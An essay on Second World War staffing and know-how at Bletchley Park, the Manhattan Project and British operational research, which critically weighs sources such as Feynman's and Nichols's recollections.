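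By the summer of 1941, Mahon wrote, the remaining problem was one of perfecting methods, gaining experience, finding staff "and above all of training staff". He had earned first-class results in French and German at Cambridge, and he was running the hut three years after he joined it. According to Bletchley Park, his predecessor, Hugh Alexander, kept the group of codebreakers small so that none of them would be idle. The group could be small because clerks and machines left the experts with relatively few decisions.

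### The missing clerks and typists

Because the work was divided, each step depended on the others. By October 1941 Bletchley had some of the best codebreakers in the world but, according to the encyclopedia article *Bletchley Park*, it could not get enough typists and unskilled staff to make full use of the codebreakers' skills. This shortage was the main complaint in the letter that four of them sent to Churchill that month.

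Their requests were small. The section that searched messages with punched cards had stopped working at night because its staff were exhausted, which delayed finding the naval keys by at least twelve hours every day. The section needed about 20 untrained women clerks. Hut 6 could not decode all of its messages from the Middle East because it was short of about 20 trained typists. The writers also complained that Wrens had been due to take over testing the bombe results since July but still had not, so people in both huts had to do it on top of their other work.

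Forty people would have been under 3 percent of Bletchley's staff the following March. Officials may have thought that clerks mattered less than mathematicians, or simply that every department was asking for typists. Either way, the delay mattered, because if a naval key arrived twelve hours late, a convoy might already have met the submarines.

Churchill's order to give the codebreakers what they wanted was a sensible response to the shortage of clerks and typists. The clerks needed no training in codebreaking and the typists already knew how to type, so most of them could start helping soon after they arrived.

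### The naval blackout of 1942

In June 1941, when Hut 8 first read the main naval key without delay, the Admiralty rerouted convoys so successfully that submarines in the North Atlantic sighted none for the first 23 days of the month. Extra staff were much less help early in 1942, when the Atlantic submarines changed to an Enigma with a fourth wheel and Hut 8 could not read their messages for about eleven months. It could still read the key used in German home waters, so its staff and methods were still effective.

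The fourth wheel stayed still during each message, but operators could set it to any of 26 positions, so the existing bombes would have to do up to 26 times as much work for each order of the other three wheels. Bletchley had 15 bombes in November 1941. It would have needed about 390 to test the new settings as quickly as those 15 had tested the old ones, more than Bletchley and the US Navy had together at the end of the war.

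Hiring more clerks would not have produced those machines or the text needed for cribs. Engineers could help by building faster bombes, but these were not ready in time to end the blackout. As in 1941, Hut 8 needed captured material. On 30 October 1942 British sailors boarded a sinking submarine, U-559, in the Mediterranean and recovered a codebook the Germans used for short weather reports. Two of the sailors drowned when the submarine sank.

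The book allowed Hut 8 to predict the text of some reports. The codebreakers then found that submarines sent these reports with the fourth wheel in a neutral position, which made the machine behave like the old three-wheel Enigma. The existing bombes could handle that, and Hut 8 broke the submarine key again in December.

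## Drafted technicians and machine operators at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge

The Wrens who ran Bletchley's bombes did useful work without knowing what was in the messages. The Manhattan Project put thousands of people in a similar position. At Los Alamos, many were drafted soldiers with some technical schooling. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project separated uranium, many were young women straight out of high school. Both groups did well at narrow jobs, but one physicist at Los Alamos decided secrecy was slowing his team and got permission to tell them what they were working on.

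### The Special Engineer Detachment

By 1943 the Manhattan Project was short of technicians, and the draft threatened to take some of those it had. On 22 May the Army authorized the Special Engineer Detachment so that technical workers drafted from the Manhattan District could return directly to it as soldiers, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Special Engineer Detachment* (2014). The first roster had 334 men.

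The Manhattan District soon needed more men. Its recruiters visited universities to find students who were about to be drafted, and they searched Army training centers and the Army Specialized Training Program, which sent able soldiers to college. They also searched the National Roster and asked colleges which of their graduates the Army had already taken. According to Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, the men they found averaged 133 on the Army's general classification test, the highest average of any unit.

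Monroe Messinger, a graduate of the City College of New York, was studying surveying at the University of Illinois under the Army program when visitors from Washington questioned him about chemistry and photography without saying why. Late one night he was ordered to pack and board a train with about 20 other men, none of whom knew where they were going. His group, which had grown to 35, was the first from the Detachment to reach Los Alamos. He tested explosives there and later moved to a unit that used high-speed cameras, so the recruiters had matched his skills to the work.

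The Special Engineer Detachment had nearly 475 men at Los Alamos by the end of 1943 and 1,823 in October 1945, according to doc.surf's *special engineer detachment*. At Oak Ridge, it peaked at 1,257 in September 1945. The museum gives 1,823 as the total for the whole District, but this is probably the Los Alamos figure, since a District total of 1,823 would leave only 566 men for Los Alamos and every other site besides Oak Ridge. *Special Engineer Detachment*, an encyclopedia article, puts the whole unit at 6,032 in December 1945.

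By July 1945 members of the Detachment made up half of the laboratory's staff, according to doc.surf. This may be slightly high, because Seidel's *Scientists in uniform* (1993) puts everyone in uniform, including members of the Women's Army Corps, at 42 percent of the laboratory.

About 29 percent of the men at Los Alamos had college degrees, compared with about two-thirds at Oak Ridge. Although Los Alamos was the research laboratory, it also needed many machinists, mechanics and electronics technicians. Al Van Vessem helped bolt together the first test bomb, according to *A Sailor in the Los Alamos Navy*. Others did research. At the project's Chicago laboratory, Donald Ames, who had finished a chemistry degree in December 1943, made some of the first measurements of the light that plutonium compounds absorb.

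It is hard to say how soon most of these men first completed a useful task. A machinist could presumably start within days, because he already knew his trade. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History records that Haskell Sheinberg's first assignment was to purify plutonium under Arthur Wahl, a co-discoverer of the element, but there is no date for his first usable batch. Martin Whitaker, who directed one of the Oak Ridge laboratories, wrote in 1945 that the soldiers "rapidly adjusted themselves" and that some of them supervised civilians. He was writing to thank them, so he had little reason to mention anyone who had failed.

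### Military duties and laboratory work

The soldiers worked beside civilians but lived under Army rules. At first they had to get up early for exercises, drills and inspections, and Los Alamos had not prepared adequate housing for them. George Kistiakowsky, who ran the explosives work, complained to General Groves that the men could not live like this and also do a long day of scientific work. He asked for better quarters and less training. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the Detachment as exempt from drill, which probably reflects the rules after complaints like his.

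Rank caused less trouble than it might have. About two-thirds of the men at Los Alamos were sergeants or higher, and Whitaker wrote that a private might supervise a sergeant without either minding. Lewis (2021) reports in *Trinity by the Numbers* that Women's Army Corps members who did calculations by hand earned less than civilians doing the same job.

### The punched-card computing group

Some of the Detachment's men operated IBM accounting machines, which businesses used for payrolls and sales records and Los Alamos used to simulate implosion. Each card in a deck held numbers for one point in the material, and running the deck through the machines once moved the simulation forward by a short interval of time. Each run took about a dozen machine steps, and the operators carried the cards from one machine to the next.

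Even simple arithmetic took many steps. In Archer's example, averaging two numbers took 11 operations on three machines. Most of the multiplying machines could not divide, so operators used them to multiply the sum by 0.5. One machine copied both numbers and a 5 onto a new card, another sorted the card into the deck, and a third added, shifted the decimal point, multiplied and punched the answer. An operator could do all of this correctly without knowing what the numbers represented.

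None of the operators had used such machines before. Naomi Livesay, a mathematician who arrived in February 1944, was the only person at Los Alamos with formal training on them. She trained and supervised about 20 operators, who worked in three shifts a day, six days a week. She and two physicists, Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson, had the program ready before the machines arrived. *On the origins of Lagrangian hydrodynamic methods* (Morgan and Archer, 2021) describes how they tested it that March using people with desk calculators. One person only added and another only multiplied, each passing the result to the next on a card.

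The machines arrived on 4 April and the first calculation began within a week. Archer dates its completion to May, while Lewis says it took three months. The operators therefore gave the theorists usable results within one to three months of the machines' arrival, largely because Livesay already knew how to run the machines and the program had already been debugged.

### Feynman's explanation and the figures

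In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalled taking over a group that had done only three problems in nine months. He thought the main problem was that nobody had told the young soldiers anything. After Oppenheimer got permission from the security officers, Feynman gave the men a lecture about what they were calculating and why. They were delighted to learn they were helping to fight the war. They worked at night without supervision, improved the procedure and wrote some new programs. By his count, they then did nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate.

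Feynman seems to have been right about the later rate but wrong about the earlier one. Archer thinks Feynman gave the talk in about April 1945, and counts 12 problems from April to July, or three a month. Lewis counts eight implosion problems finished by the end of 1944, roughly the group's first nine months, or about 0.9 a month. Output therefore rose a little more than threefold. Feynman may have remembered that the first problem took three months, the figure Lewis gives, and assumed that the next two were just as slow.

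Even the threefold rise may be an overestimate. The group finished nothing in March 1945, so some of the problems it completed in April were probably under way before the talk.

The group's methods changed too. It had been running one deck of cards at a time, which left most of the machines idle. The operators began to give each problem its own color of card and run two or three at once, a few steps apart. If each problem still takes a month, running three at once lets the group finish three a month instead of one. In principle this change could account for nearly all of the increase.

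Archer and Lewis both say the operators introduced the colored cards after the talk, so the talk may be part of the reason they did. But anyone who noticed that a multiplier was idle could have had the same idea without knowing about the bomb.

The operators also invented a way to correct errors mid-calculation, which depended more on understanding the work. Shortly before the first bomb test, the physicist Robert Christy wanted a result within about a month, and the group put everything else aside. When someone found an error several cycles back, there was no time to start again. The operators noticed that a mistake on one card spoiled only the cards near it in the next cycle, and a few more in the cycle after that. They reran a small deck of about ten cards around the error while the full deck of 50 kept going. The small deck moved faster, so it caught up, and they swapped in the correct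 cards.

Someone who knew that neighboring cards stood for neighboring points in the material could see why the error spread slowly, though a careful operator might also have worked it out from the numbers alone. Either way, the group was working independently by then, about fourteen months after the machines arrived. Feynman was away for three days after his wife's death that June. When he came back and tried to stop the group from running several decks, they told him to get out.

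Several other things had changed by the spring of 1945:

- **Machines.** Since November 1944 the group had used special multipliers that could handle three numbers at once, and two of them could divide. These must have helped, but they cannot explain the sudden rise by themselves, because the group had them during the unproductive March.
- **Leadership.** Frankel had lost his place in January. Feynman recalled that he had neglected the work to make a machine print tables of arctangents, which nobody needed, and Lewis adds that he got on badly with the soldiers. Feynman got on well with them.
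- **Practice and urgency.** Operators who had been there from the start had a year's experience, and everyone was working towards a test in July.

Feynman's memoir is good evidence that he gave the talk and that the operators then worked with great energy and some ingenuity, but it cannot show how much of the increase came from the talk. Archer and Lewis repeat his explanation, but Archer takes it from Feynman's reminiscences, so Archer's account is not independent confirmation. Feynman was also praising a team he had led, and he left out Livesay, whose supervision suggests that Feynman exaggerated the soldiers' neglect. The talk probably helped, but its effect was almost certainly much smaller than ninefold.

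The people who calculated by hand never got such a talk. One of them told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that she knew only that the work was connected with the war and would probably end it quickly if it succeeded. When Feynman raced this group against the new machines in April 1944, they kept up for about two days before they tired. They were fast because each person had one simple operation to do, and knowing about implosion would have done little to speed them up.

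### The calutron operators at Oak Ridge

The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge separated uranium isotopes with calutrons, which Ernest Lawrence had developed from the cyclotron. A calutron sent a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field inside a vacuum tank. The field bent the paths of the lighter uranium-235 atoms more sharply, so they landed in a different place from the uranium-238. The tanks stood in long loops called racetracks, with 96 tanks to a track in one set of buildings. Operators had to watch the dials for each unit and adjust the controls to keep it running well.

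Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer in charge of the Manhattan District, worried that running the uranium plant at Oak Ridge might take hundreds or even thousands of people with doctorates. Tennessee Eastman, the company that ran the plant, instead trained local women, many of them just out of high school. The National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls* puts their number at about 10,000. According to the Tennessee Encyclopedia, the jobs paid better than those in the textile mills, which offered most of the other work open to them.

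The company taught them to run the controls but didn't tell them what the machines produced. Nichols remembered several cover stories, including one about a catalyst that would help bombers fly farther. Other workers heard only that the work would help win the war.

The story that the women outperformed the scientists comes from Nichols, whose recollections appear in ANS Nuclear Cafe's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* (2025). Nichols recalled telling Lawrence that the women were outproducing his PhDs. Lawrence thought he was crazy, but they checked and found it was true. Lawrence said the scientists weren't trying, so Nichols told him to make them try, and the women outproduced them again. Nichols thought this was because the women "were trained like soldiers", while the scientists kept stopping to investigate small movements of the dials. The Department of Energy (2018)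 adds that when something went wrong, the women simply called a supervisor.

This account is believable, but it is the recollection of one man, who was responsible for the plant. He gave no output figures and did not say how many machines took part or how long the contest lasted. He was also pleased by its effect on the morale of Tennessee Eastman's workers, so he had a reason to tell the story well.

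The two teams also normally had different jobs. Lawrence's scientists started up each new unit and ran it until they had worked out a routine for operating it. They then handed it over to Tennessee Eastman, which taught the women that routine. A short contest measures only the output lost while investigating an odd reading, not any later improvement to the machine.

### When the purpose of the work mattered

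In the same lecture, Feynman told his operators that they were helping to win the war and explained what the numbers meant, for example that a higher pressure meant a bigger release of energy. The calutron operators had also heard that they were helping to win the war, or a cover story that served the same purpose, but not what their numbers meant. Their success suggests that people can do a job well without understanding the science, provided that somebody else has already decided what to do about each reading and is nearby when something happens that the instructions don't cover. It is not evidence that people work well without any idea why the job matters.

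The punched-card operators started with a job like that and later redesigned it. They had to judge which errors mattered and find ways to save time, and knowing what the numbers meant probably helped with both. They were also unusually able. One of them, John Kemeny, later helped invent the programming language BASIC. The same lecture might have helped less if the Army had selected the operators less carefully or if their supervisors had not wanted suggestions.

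Explaining the work also had a cost in security, because David Greenglass, a machinist in the Detachment, was spying for the Soviet Union.

Feynman also told a story about Oak Ridge that is harder to attribute to enthusiasm. Emilio Segrè visited because the staff could not get their measurements of uranium-235 right, and he saw workers wheeling around a tank of uranium solution. The Army had assumed the plant would never hold enough purified uranium to be dangerous. It did not know that a chain reaction needs far less uranium in water, which slows the neutrons down. Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain how to make the plant safe, and a lieutenant told him to give the staff only the safety rules, without explaining them.

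Feynman refused, arguing that people could not follow such rules unless they understood them, and a colonel gave way after thinking for five minutes. The engineers then set up small groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant. Feynman is again the only source for this account, but his argument was sound, because the rules would have covered only the dangers he had seen and the engineers were designing a new plant.

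## Early results of British operational research

British operational research gave civilian scientists permanent jobs doing the kind of work Feynman did on his visit to Oak Ridge. They worked at the headquarters of the forces they advised and had access to the records of recent operations. They often had useful advice within weeks or months, but that advice could take another year to affect results in battle.

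### Three groups, 1939 to 1941

Fighter Command's operational research section started in September 1939 with people and methods from Bawdsey. Patrick Blackett, a physicist who had fought at the Battle of Jutland in the First World War, formed the next group at the Army's Anti-Aircraft Command. *Patrick M. S. Blackett*, a biography from INFORMS, the field's professional society, dates the request for the group to August 1940, and the Air Ministry dates the group itself to September. In March 1941 Blackett became scientific adviser to the head of RAF Coastal Command, whose aircraft protected shipping and hunted German submarines. A full section formed under him that June.

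Blackett had sat on the Air Ministry's air defense committee since the mid-1930s and had worked on detecting submarines, so he was not a complete newcomer. His dates show how soon an experienced adviser could be useful in a new post. A scientist with no military background would probably have taken longer.

By then Fighter Command's section had reported likely minefields and also worked in the filter room, where staff combined the radar stations' reports. Its members stood beside the staff and helped them decide which readings to believe. The evidence about one approaching Dornier bomber's height was contradictory and included a direct reading of 5,000 feet. The scientist on duty settled on 18,000 feet, and fighters found the bomber at that height.

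In the late summer of 1940, mass raids sometimes overloaded the system. The section tested how much information the radar operators, telephone staff and plotters could handle, to find the weakest links. In its report, it recommended sharing the filtering among regional headquarters. Fighter Command had already begun to do this in the far north, but the Air Ministry credits the section with persuading it to do the same for the rest of the chain.

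The section was less successful at finding better filter room staff. It persuaded Fighter Command to replace sergeants with commissioned officers, who had more authority over the radar stations. The RAF's selection center then decided that stockbrokers would suit the work and sent "officers of high, but not the right calibre".

### Aiming guns by radar

An anti-aircraft shell could take twenty seconds to reach a high-flying bomber. In that time a bomber flying at 240 miles an hour would cover about 2,350 yards, so the gunners had to aim well over a mile ahead of it. A mechanical calculator called a predictor worked out where to aim and when the shell should burst.

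Predictors worked best when the crew could see the aircraft and follow it smoothly. At night the crew had to rely on radar, whose readings jumped about. If two readings taken ten seconds apart are each wrong by 50 yards, in opposite directions, the predictor's estimate of the bomber's speed will be wrong by 10 yards a second. That adds 200 yards of error during the 20 seconds a shell takes to arrive. Averaging readings over a longer period reduces the error, but the bomber may turn in the meantime.

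The early sets also measured only direction and distance, but the crew needed the angle of elevation to work out height. An aircraft 6,000 yards away at an angle of 30 degrees is 3,000 yards up, and an error of one degree changes the calculated height by about 90 yards.

Blackett recalled in a 1953 essay that his group began with plotting methods that needed only pencil, paper and firing tables. It then helped to design simple plotting machines that factories could make in a few weeks. The batteries could use these methods and machines while the group went on to the harder work of connecting radar to the existing predictors.

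The group also spent many nights at gun sites during the raids on London. Its members compared the errors of carefully adjusted radar sets with the slope and surface of the ground and the position of nearby metal huts. They found that the surroundings interfered with the readings, which nobody could have learned from a set on a good test site. The Army therefore covered the ground around the receivers with wire netting to make it level and uniform.

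### The fall in shells per aircraft

The Naval Submarine League credits the work of Blackett's group with cutting the number of shells needed to shoot down an aircraft from 20,000 to 4,000. Wikipedia gives 20,000 for September 1940, 4,087 for January 1941 and 2,963 for February. By these figures, the guns became about five times as efficient in the four months to January, but the group's work was only one of several possible reasons.

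September was an unusually bad baseline because General Frederick Pile, who led Anti-Aircraft Command, had let the London batteries fire heavily at bombers they could not locate, partly to encourage the public with the noise. Any return to aimed fire would have reduced the number of shells per aircraft.

Many of the gunners were also beginners. Pile's despatch in The London Gazette (1947) records that 70,000 recruits had their first anti-aircraft training on gun sites during the first three months of the battle, so by January many crews had much more practice. From November, a radio school at Petersham trained about sixty scientists to use radar. Pile wrote that many were straight from university and that they lived and worked on the gun sites. Searchlights also improved, and Fighter Command's despatch in The London Gazette (1948) describes grouping them in threes to give a stronger light.

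The figures also depended on counting the aircraft correctly. Blackett recalled that coastal batteries seemed to need only about half as many shells per aircraft as inland batteries. The coastal crews were claiming about twice as many aircraft as they shot down, and officials could not check claims at sea by looking for wreckage, as they could inland. If January's national total had contained the same error and September's had not, the true January figure would have been about 8,000 shells, and the improvement would have been two and a half times instead of five. There is no evidence that the error was so one-sided, but the fivefold figure is only approximate.

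The group probably deserves some of the credit, because its plotting methods and wire netting dealt with real sources of error, but nobody seems to have measured how much it contributed.

### Spotting submarines from the air

Blackett had a result at Coastal Command within about a month. According to HistoryNet, he saw a chart of known submarine positions while visiting the navy's command center in Liverpool one night in April 1941. He estimated on the back of an envelope how many submarines the air patrols should have been seeing.

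An aircraft flying at 120 miles an hour, with a crew who can spot a submarine up to five miles away on either side, searches 1,200 square miles an hour. If there is one surfaced submarine in every 30,000 square miles, the crew should see one about every 25 hours. Blackett's figures implied that crews should have been seeing four times as many submarines as they were.

The section's analysis of sightings up to May 1941 helped to explain the difference. In nearly 40 percent of cases the submarine was already diving when the aircrew first saw it, and in another 20 percent only its periscope was showing. In at least 60 percent of cases, therefore, the submarine's crew had seen the aircraft first, and other submarines must have dived before the aircrew saw them.

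Most of Coastal Command's aircraft had black undersides, which hid them from searchlights at night but stood out against a cloudy sky. HistoryNet credits Blackett with discovering this problem, but the Air Ministry's history records that one of Coastal Command's groups had already asked in the spring of 1941 to paint its aircraft light blue. The operational research section encouraged these experiments with lighter paint, and by the end of the year the aircraft had white undersides and sides.

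HistoryNet reports that the proportion of surfaced submarines escaping notice fell from over two-thirds to as little as 10 percent in the best conditions. Walton, who has studied the section's work, gives a more believable improvement of 20 percent. Light reaching an aircraft's underside from the sea was only about a twentieth as bright as the sky, so even perfectly white paint looked dark against the clouds. Walton adds that the Germans were training their submarine crews less well, which may also have helped.

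### Why the depth charges failed

Aircraft attacked submarines mainly with depth charges, which crews dropped in a line and usually set to explode at a chosen depth. E. J. Williams, a physicist in Blackett's section (not the E. C. Williams who had worked at Bawdsey), analyzed the attacks up to August 1941. Only about 1 percent had definitely sunk the submarine, about 2.5 percent had probably sunk it, and another 15 percent had caused some damage.

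Aircraft crews usually set their depth charges for 100 to 150 feet. In *Blackett's War*, a review of Stephen Budiansky's book of the same name, McCue explains that the aircraft arrived an average of 50 seconds after a submarine disappeared. The planners had estimated how deep the submarine would be by then.

The depth setting may have been right for the average submarine, but the charge would almost always miss. At 8 knots the submarine could travel about 675 feet in 50 seconds, and the attacking crew could not see which way it had turned. The standard 250-pound depth charge was lethal only within about 15 to 20 feet.

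Williams noticed how much the attacks varied. In about 40 percent of them, the submarine was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds, so the crew knew fairly well where it was. In 15 seconds it could travel only about 200 feet, and the area where it might be was about one-eleventh as large as after 50 seconds.

Williams rated these submarines as about ten times more important as targets than those that had been under longer. If that rating applies to each submarine, the 40 easy targets in every 100 attacks count for 400 and the other 60 count for 60, so the easy targets offered about 87 percent of the possible sinkings. But a charge exploding 100 feet down could not reach them, because they were at or near the surface.

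The operational research section recommended setting depth charges to explode at 25 feet. According to McCue, Williams also wanted crews to drop them closer together and to concentrate on submarines that had been slow to dive.

A paper of December 1939 had already warned that attacks on long-submerged submarines would achieve little, and Coastal Command's staff knew that surfaced submarines were the best targets. Williams then used the records of nearly two years of attacks to show how many good chances the crews had wasted.

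The section also asked for a stronger explosive, since a small increase in the lethal radius could greatly improve a charge's chance of success. If the charge is equally likely to miss in any direction, that chance is proportional to the volume within which it is lethal, and so to the cube of the radius. Increasing the radius by 20 percent, say from 15 feet to 18, multiplies the volume by 1.2³, or about 1.73, which makes the charge about 73 percent more likely to succeed.

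This rule probably overstates the gain. A German submarine was usually over 200 feet long, so errors along its length mattered less than errors to the side or in depth. If only those two directions counted, three extra feet would still give a good gain of 44 percent (1.2² = 1.44).

### From advice to sinkings

Coastal Command could repaint its own aircraft, but it needed other organizations to supply better weapons.

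| Recommendation | Section's case | In use | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paint | Mid-1941 | By the end of 1941 | Coastal Command's own aircraft |
| Stronger explosive | 1941 | April 1942 | The Admiralty, which allocated explosives |
| Depth charges set for 25 feet | Second half of 1941 | July 1942 | A new firing device |

The RAF eventually adopted Williams's recommendations and the proportion of successful attacks rose greatly, as McCue writes, but the change took longer than McCue's account suggests. According to the Air Ministry, crews in 1941 could not make a charge explode shallower than 100 feet. The device that worked at 25 feet appeared about eleven months after the last attacks Williams studied, and sixteen months after Blackett's arrival. The better explosive was late because the Admiralty gave priority to torpedoes and to weapons launched from ships.

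The success rate of attacks on visible submarines rose at least thirteenfold, from 2 or 3 percent in 1941 to about 40 percent in 1944. A 20 percent larger lethal radius would explain very little of that increase. Most of it must have come from shallower explosions, better aim and more practice.

The section made at least one poor judgment about aiming. It put a lot of effort into a low-level bombsight that worked only at a preset height and turned out badly, and it was pessimistic about the Mark III, which came into use in mid-1943 and was the only successful visual sight for low-level bombing. Even then, crews sank more submarines by judging the moment of release by eye than by using a sight, so they deserve much of the credit for the improvement.

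Other useful advice needed no new equipment. In 1941 aircraft sent to protect distant convoys failed to find them nearly 80 percent of the time, and the section introduced better search patterns. Cecil Gordon, a biologist, worked out a simple formula for scheduling maintenance that doubled the hours each aircraft could fly in a month, according to HistoryNet.

### Why the scientists worked at headquarters

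In a 1941 note, *Scientists at the Operational Level*, Blackett argued that an operational research section should belong to the command it served. The section worked from the signals, track charts, combat reports and weather records kept in the operations room. Secrecy rules generally kept these from the technical laboratories, so scientists had to work in or near that room to get them.

The scientists also needed the commander's attention. The head of each RAF section reported to the commander-in-chief. Harold Larnder, who moved from Fighter Command to lead Coastal Command's section, compared its position in 1943 to that of a court jester, who could say what nobody else would dare to. He told his staff to use this privilege but not abuse it. They were to consult the officers concerned while preparing a report and include those officers' comments when they sent it up.

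Larnder applied different rules to reports for outsiders. If the section had found that Coastal Command was using some equipment badly and had worked out the best way to use it, these reports were to describe the best way without mentioning the misuse. Historians who rely on the widely circulated reports may therefore underestimate how much went wrong.

Coastal Command's section never had more than about 25 members, and from mid-1943 it worked in four groups of about four. Small groups probably made it easier for senior scientists to keep thinking about the main problems. But six members were, or later became, Fellows of the Royal Society, so it is hard to separate the effect of small teams from that of exceptional people.

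The methods were usually simple enough for a scientist to use at once. INFORMS's *The Origins of OR* describes much of the wartime work as gathering data and doing basic statistics. Blackett's note gives an example of the judgment required. Calculations suggest that weapon A is 50 percent more efficient than weapon B, but in action A has two successes and B has four. If the forces used both equally and the calculations were right, A would still have two or fewer of the six successes about 18 percent of the time, so the results are weak evidence that B is better.

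According to Walton, the section found that radar operators in the bottom 15 percent of their training classes never detected a submarine, so it recommended tests to remove the weakest. This was reasonable, but even good operators seldom met a submarine, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many weak operators there were and how long they flew.

### Choosing the problem

Blackett thought that operational research groups had found most of the vital problems themselves. The best example comes from the Admiralty, where he took charge of naval operational research at the turn of 1942. While working on his assigned problem, how well ships and aircraft protected convoys, he noticed that the number of ships lost from a convoy hardly depended on its size.

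If submarines sink three ships from a convoy whether it has 30 ships or 60, two convoys of 30 will lose six ships between them, while one convoy of 60 will lose three. Another analyst later explained the pattern by noting that merchant ships fill the inside of a convoy, while escorts guard its edge. Doubling the length and width makes room for four times as many ships but only doubles the edge, so twice as many escorts can guard it.

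Larger convoys went against Royal Navy doctrine. Before recommending them, Blackett asked himself which convoy size he would choose if his own children had to cross the Atlantic. McCue credits the switch to larger convoys with a sharp fall in losses, though the Allies were also adding escorts and aircraft.

Commanders did not always welcome advice they had not asked for. When Blackett and Williams wanted more bombers to hunt submarines in the Bay of Biscay, Air Marshal John Slessor objected that nobody could forecast a battle, or choose the weapons for it, "by doing sums". He still called operational research "absolutely essential in any modern air force". His objection was reasonable in principle, because calculations based on past operations can miss a change in the enemy's tactics. McCue thinks events mostly favored the scientists.

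The US Navy's group, led by the MIT physicist Philip Morse, took a more theoretical approach. In March 1942 Morse was on a ferry that passed a tanker with a torpedo hole in its bow, and he wondered whether anyone was analyzing the submarine threat. The Navy, which had seen Blackett's paper, set up the group that year.

Officers showed Morse's team a room full of reports on encounters with submarines. The scientists read a few and talked to some of the officers who had been present at the encounters, then spent a week working out a mathematical theory of search from first principles. They used the reports to fill in the numbers only after that. Blackett usually looked for a pattern in the data first and left the theory until later.

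Morse and his colleagues worked independently almost from the start, since they decided for themselves how to approach the problem. But they were already trained researchers, and McCue does not say when patrols first used their theory.

Their group also shows that scientists did not have to belong to a single command. It was part of the Navy Department but also served the Army Air Forces. The Air Ministry judged that the Army Air Forces cooperated with the group at least as well as the Navy did. Access to records and to the people in charge probably mattered more than a section's formal place in the organization.

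### Sections that lost touch

Fighter Command's section became the largest in Britain, partly because it took on much routine statistical work. The Air Ministry's history concludes that this diluted the scientific staff and made the section lose its best research qualities. Coastal Command avoided the problem by giving such work to a small statistical section, and Bomber Command gave it to a subsection with punched-card machines.

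In 1943 Fighter Command's section moved from the headquarters at Stanmore to Garston, near Watford. There it was cut off from the operations and intelligence staff, and its work soon got worse. It later returned to the headquarters. The section was also losing people to new groups around then, so distance may not have been the only cause of the decline.

Even scientists at headquarters could have no part in an important decision. Coastal Command once decided, at a meeting without its scientists, to develop a 600-pound bomb to replace the 250-pound depth charge. According to the Air Ministry's history, this was almost certainly a mistake, because the depth charge remained the best weapon of its type throughout the war.

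The RAF's Middle East section opened in February 1942 but did not reach full strength until after the Battle of El Alamein that autumn. This was too late for the months of preparation before the battle, when air operations were most intense and its advice could have been most useful.

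## Sending people to carry know-how between Britain and the United States

Patrick Blackett's paper was enough to prompt the US Navy to start an operational research group, but few wartime skills spread so easily in writing. Britain and the United States also sent each other people, partly to pass on *tacit knowledge*, which people can show and practise but have not fully written down.

### Copying a laser

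In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how such knowledge spreads by following British laboratories that were trying to copy a powerful new gas laser. Raising the gas pressure gives a laser more power, but an electric current through dense gas tends to collapse into a spark. A Canadian defense laboratory had avoided this by sending the current in very short pulses across the tube instead of along it. It announced the laser early in 1970, and by the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to.

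Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded did so through visits, telephone calls or the arrival of someone who knew how to build one. Of the 12 main transfers of information he traced, four involved a person relocating for a long period.

Visits often failed too, because the experts did not know which details mattered. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

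His evidence leaves open whether the missing knowledge could have been written down. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article contained "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The British universities were competing, and some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. Collins (2001) later defined tacit knowledge to include both what people cannot write down and what they have not written down. Better documents could help with the second kind. But when a later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, an American group planning to follow it still telephoned the authors first, and changed the electrode material as a result.

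Researchers who taught visitors also had less time for research. One of the laser's inventors stopped development for a year to meet the demand for talks and conference appearances.

### Four Americans at Bletchley Park

In February 1941, Abraham Sinkov and Leo Rosen of the US Army, and Robert Weeks and Prescott Currier of the US Navy, brought Bletchley a copy of Purple, the Japanese diplomatic cipher machine. Rosen, who had designed the first copy, showed the British how it worked.

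The British had decided not to discuss Enigma. John Tiltman argued that the visitors would notice which rooms they could not enter, and that holding back after such a generous gift would cause trouble later. According to the NSA, he went over Alastair Denniston's head to Stewart Menzies, the chief of the Secret Intelligence Service. Menzies agreed to tell the Americans if they first promised in writing to share the secret only with people on an approved list, which in the Army's case had three names.

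Sinkov recalled in a 1979 interview that the British gave them a preliminary talk on Enigma shortly before they left. He learned in general terms how the codebreakers used cribs and fast machinery, but he brought home no wiring diagrams. He did not remember seeing a bombe, though Rosen did. NSA's *The International Agreements* (2021) says the visitors could go anywhere and take any notes they wanted, but this cannot have been true of Enigma.

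*The First Americans* (Sherman, 2016) reports that Sinkov expected the visit to save two years of work on German and Italian systems. His estimate is more believable for the Italian ones. The British had secretly obtained the codebook for an Italian system on which Sinkov's section had been making little progress. His staff already knew how to attack this sort of code, so the codebook was very useful to them.

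Other documents were useless without an explanation. In 1940 Gustave Bertrand, a French intelligence officer, handed Tiltman a page of five-figure groups without saying what it was, and the British filed it. They and the Americans worked for a long time to break a German diplomatic system before they realized that Bertrand had handed over its front page.

### The offer that the US Navy ignored

In August 1941 Denniston went to Washington and offered the U.S. Navy detailed information about Enigma and, eventually, a bombe. Burke (2001), in *Agnes Meyer Driscoll vs. the Enigma and the Bombe*, found that Driscoll, the Navy's chief codebreaker, disregarded the offer. One reason was her faith in her own method, a huge catalog of the machine's output, but Burke also considers personalities, scarce American resources, confused communications within the Navy and the politics of American involvement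 in Europe central.

In the simplest kind of catalog, clerks encipher one likely word at every setting and file the results. An Enigma with three wheels and no plug-board has 6 wheel orders and 26³ starting positions, so one word takes 105,456 cards. The German navy's 336 wheel orders raise this to about 5.9 million, before counting plug-board settings. Driscoll's catalog was more sophisticated and did not depend on one word, but it still needed an enormous amount of searching. Her group spent about a year and a half on the method, and it failed.

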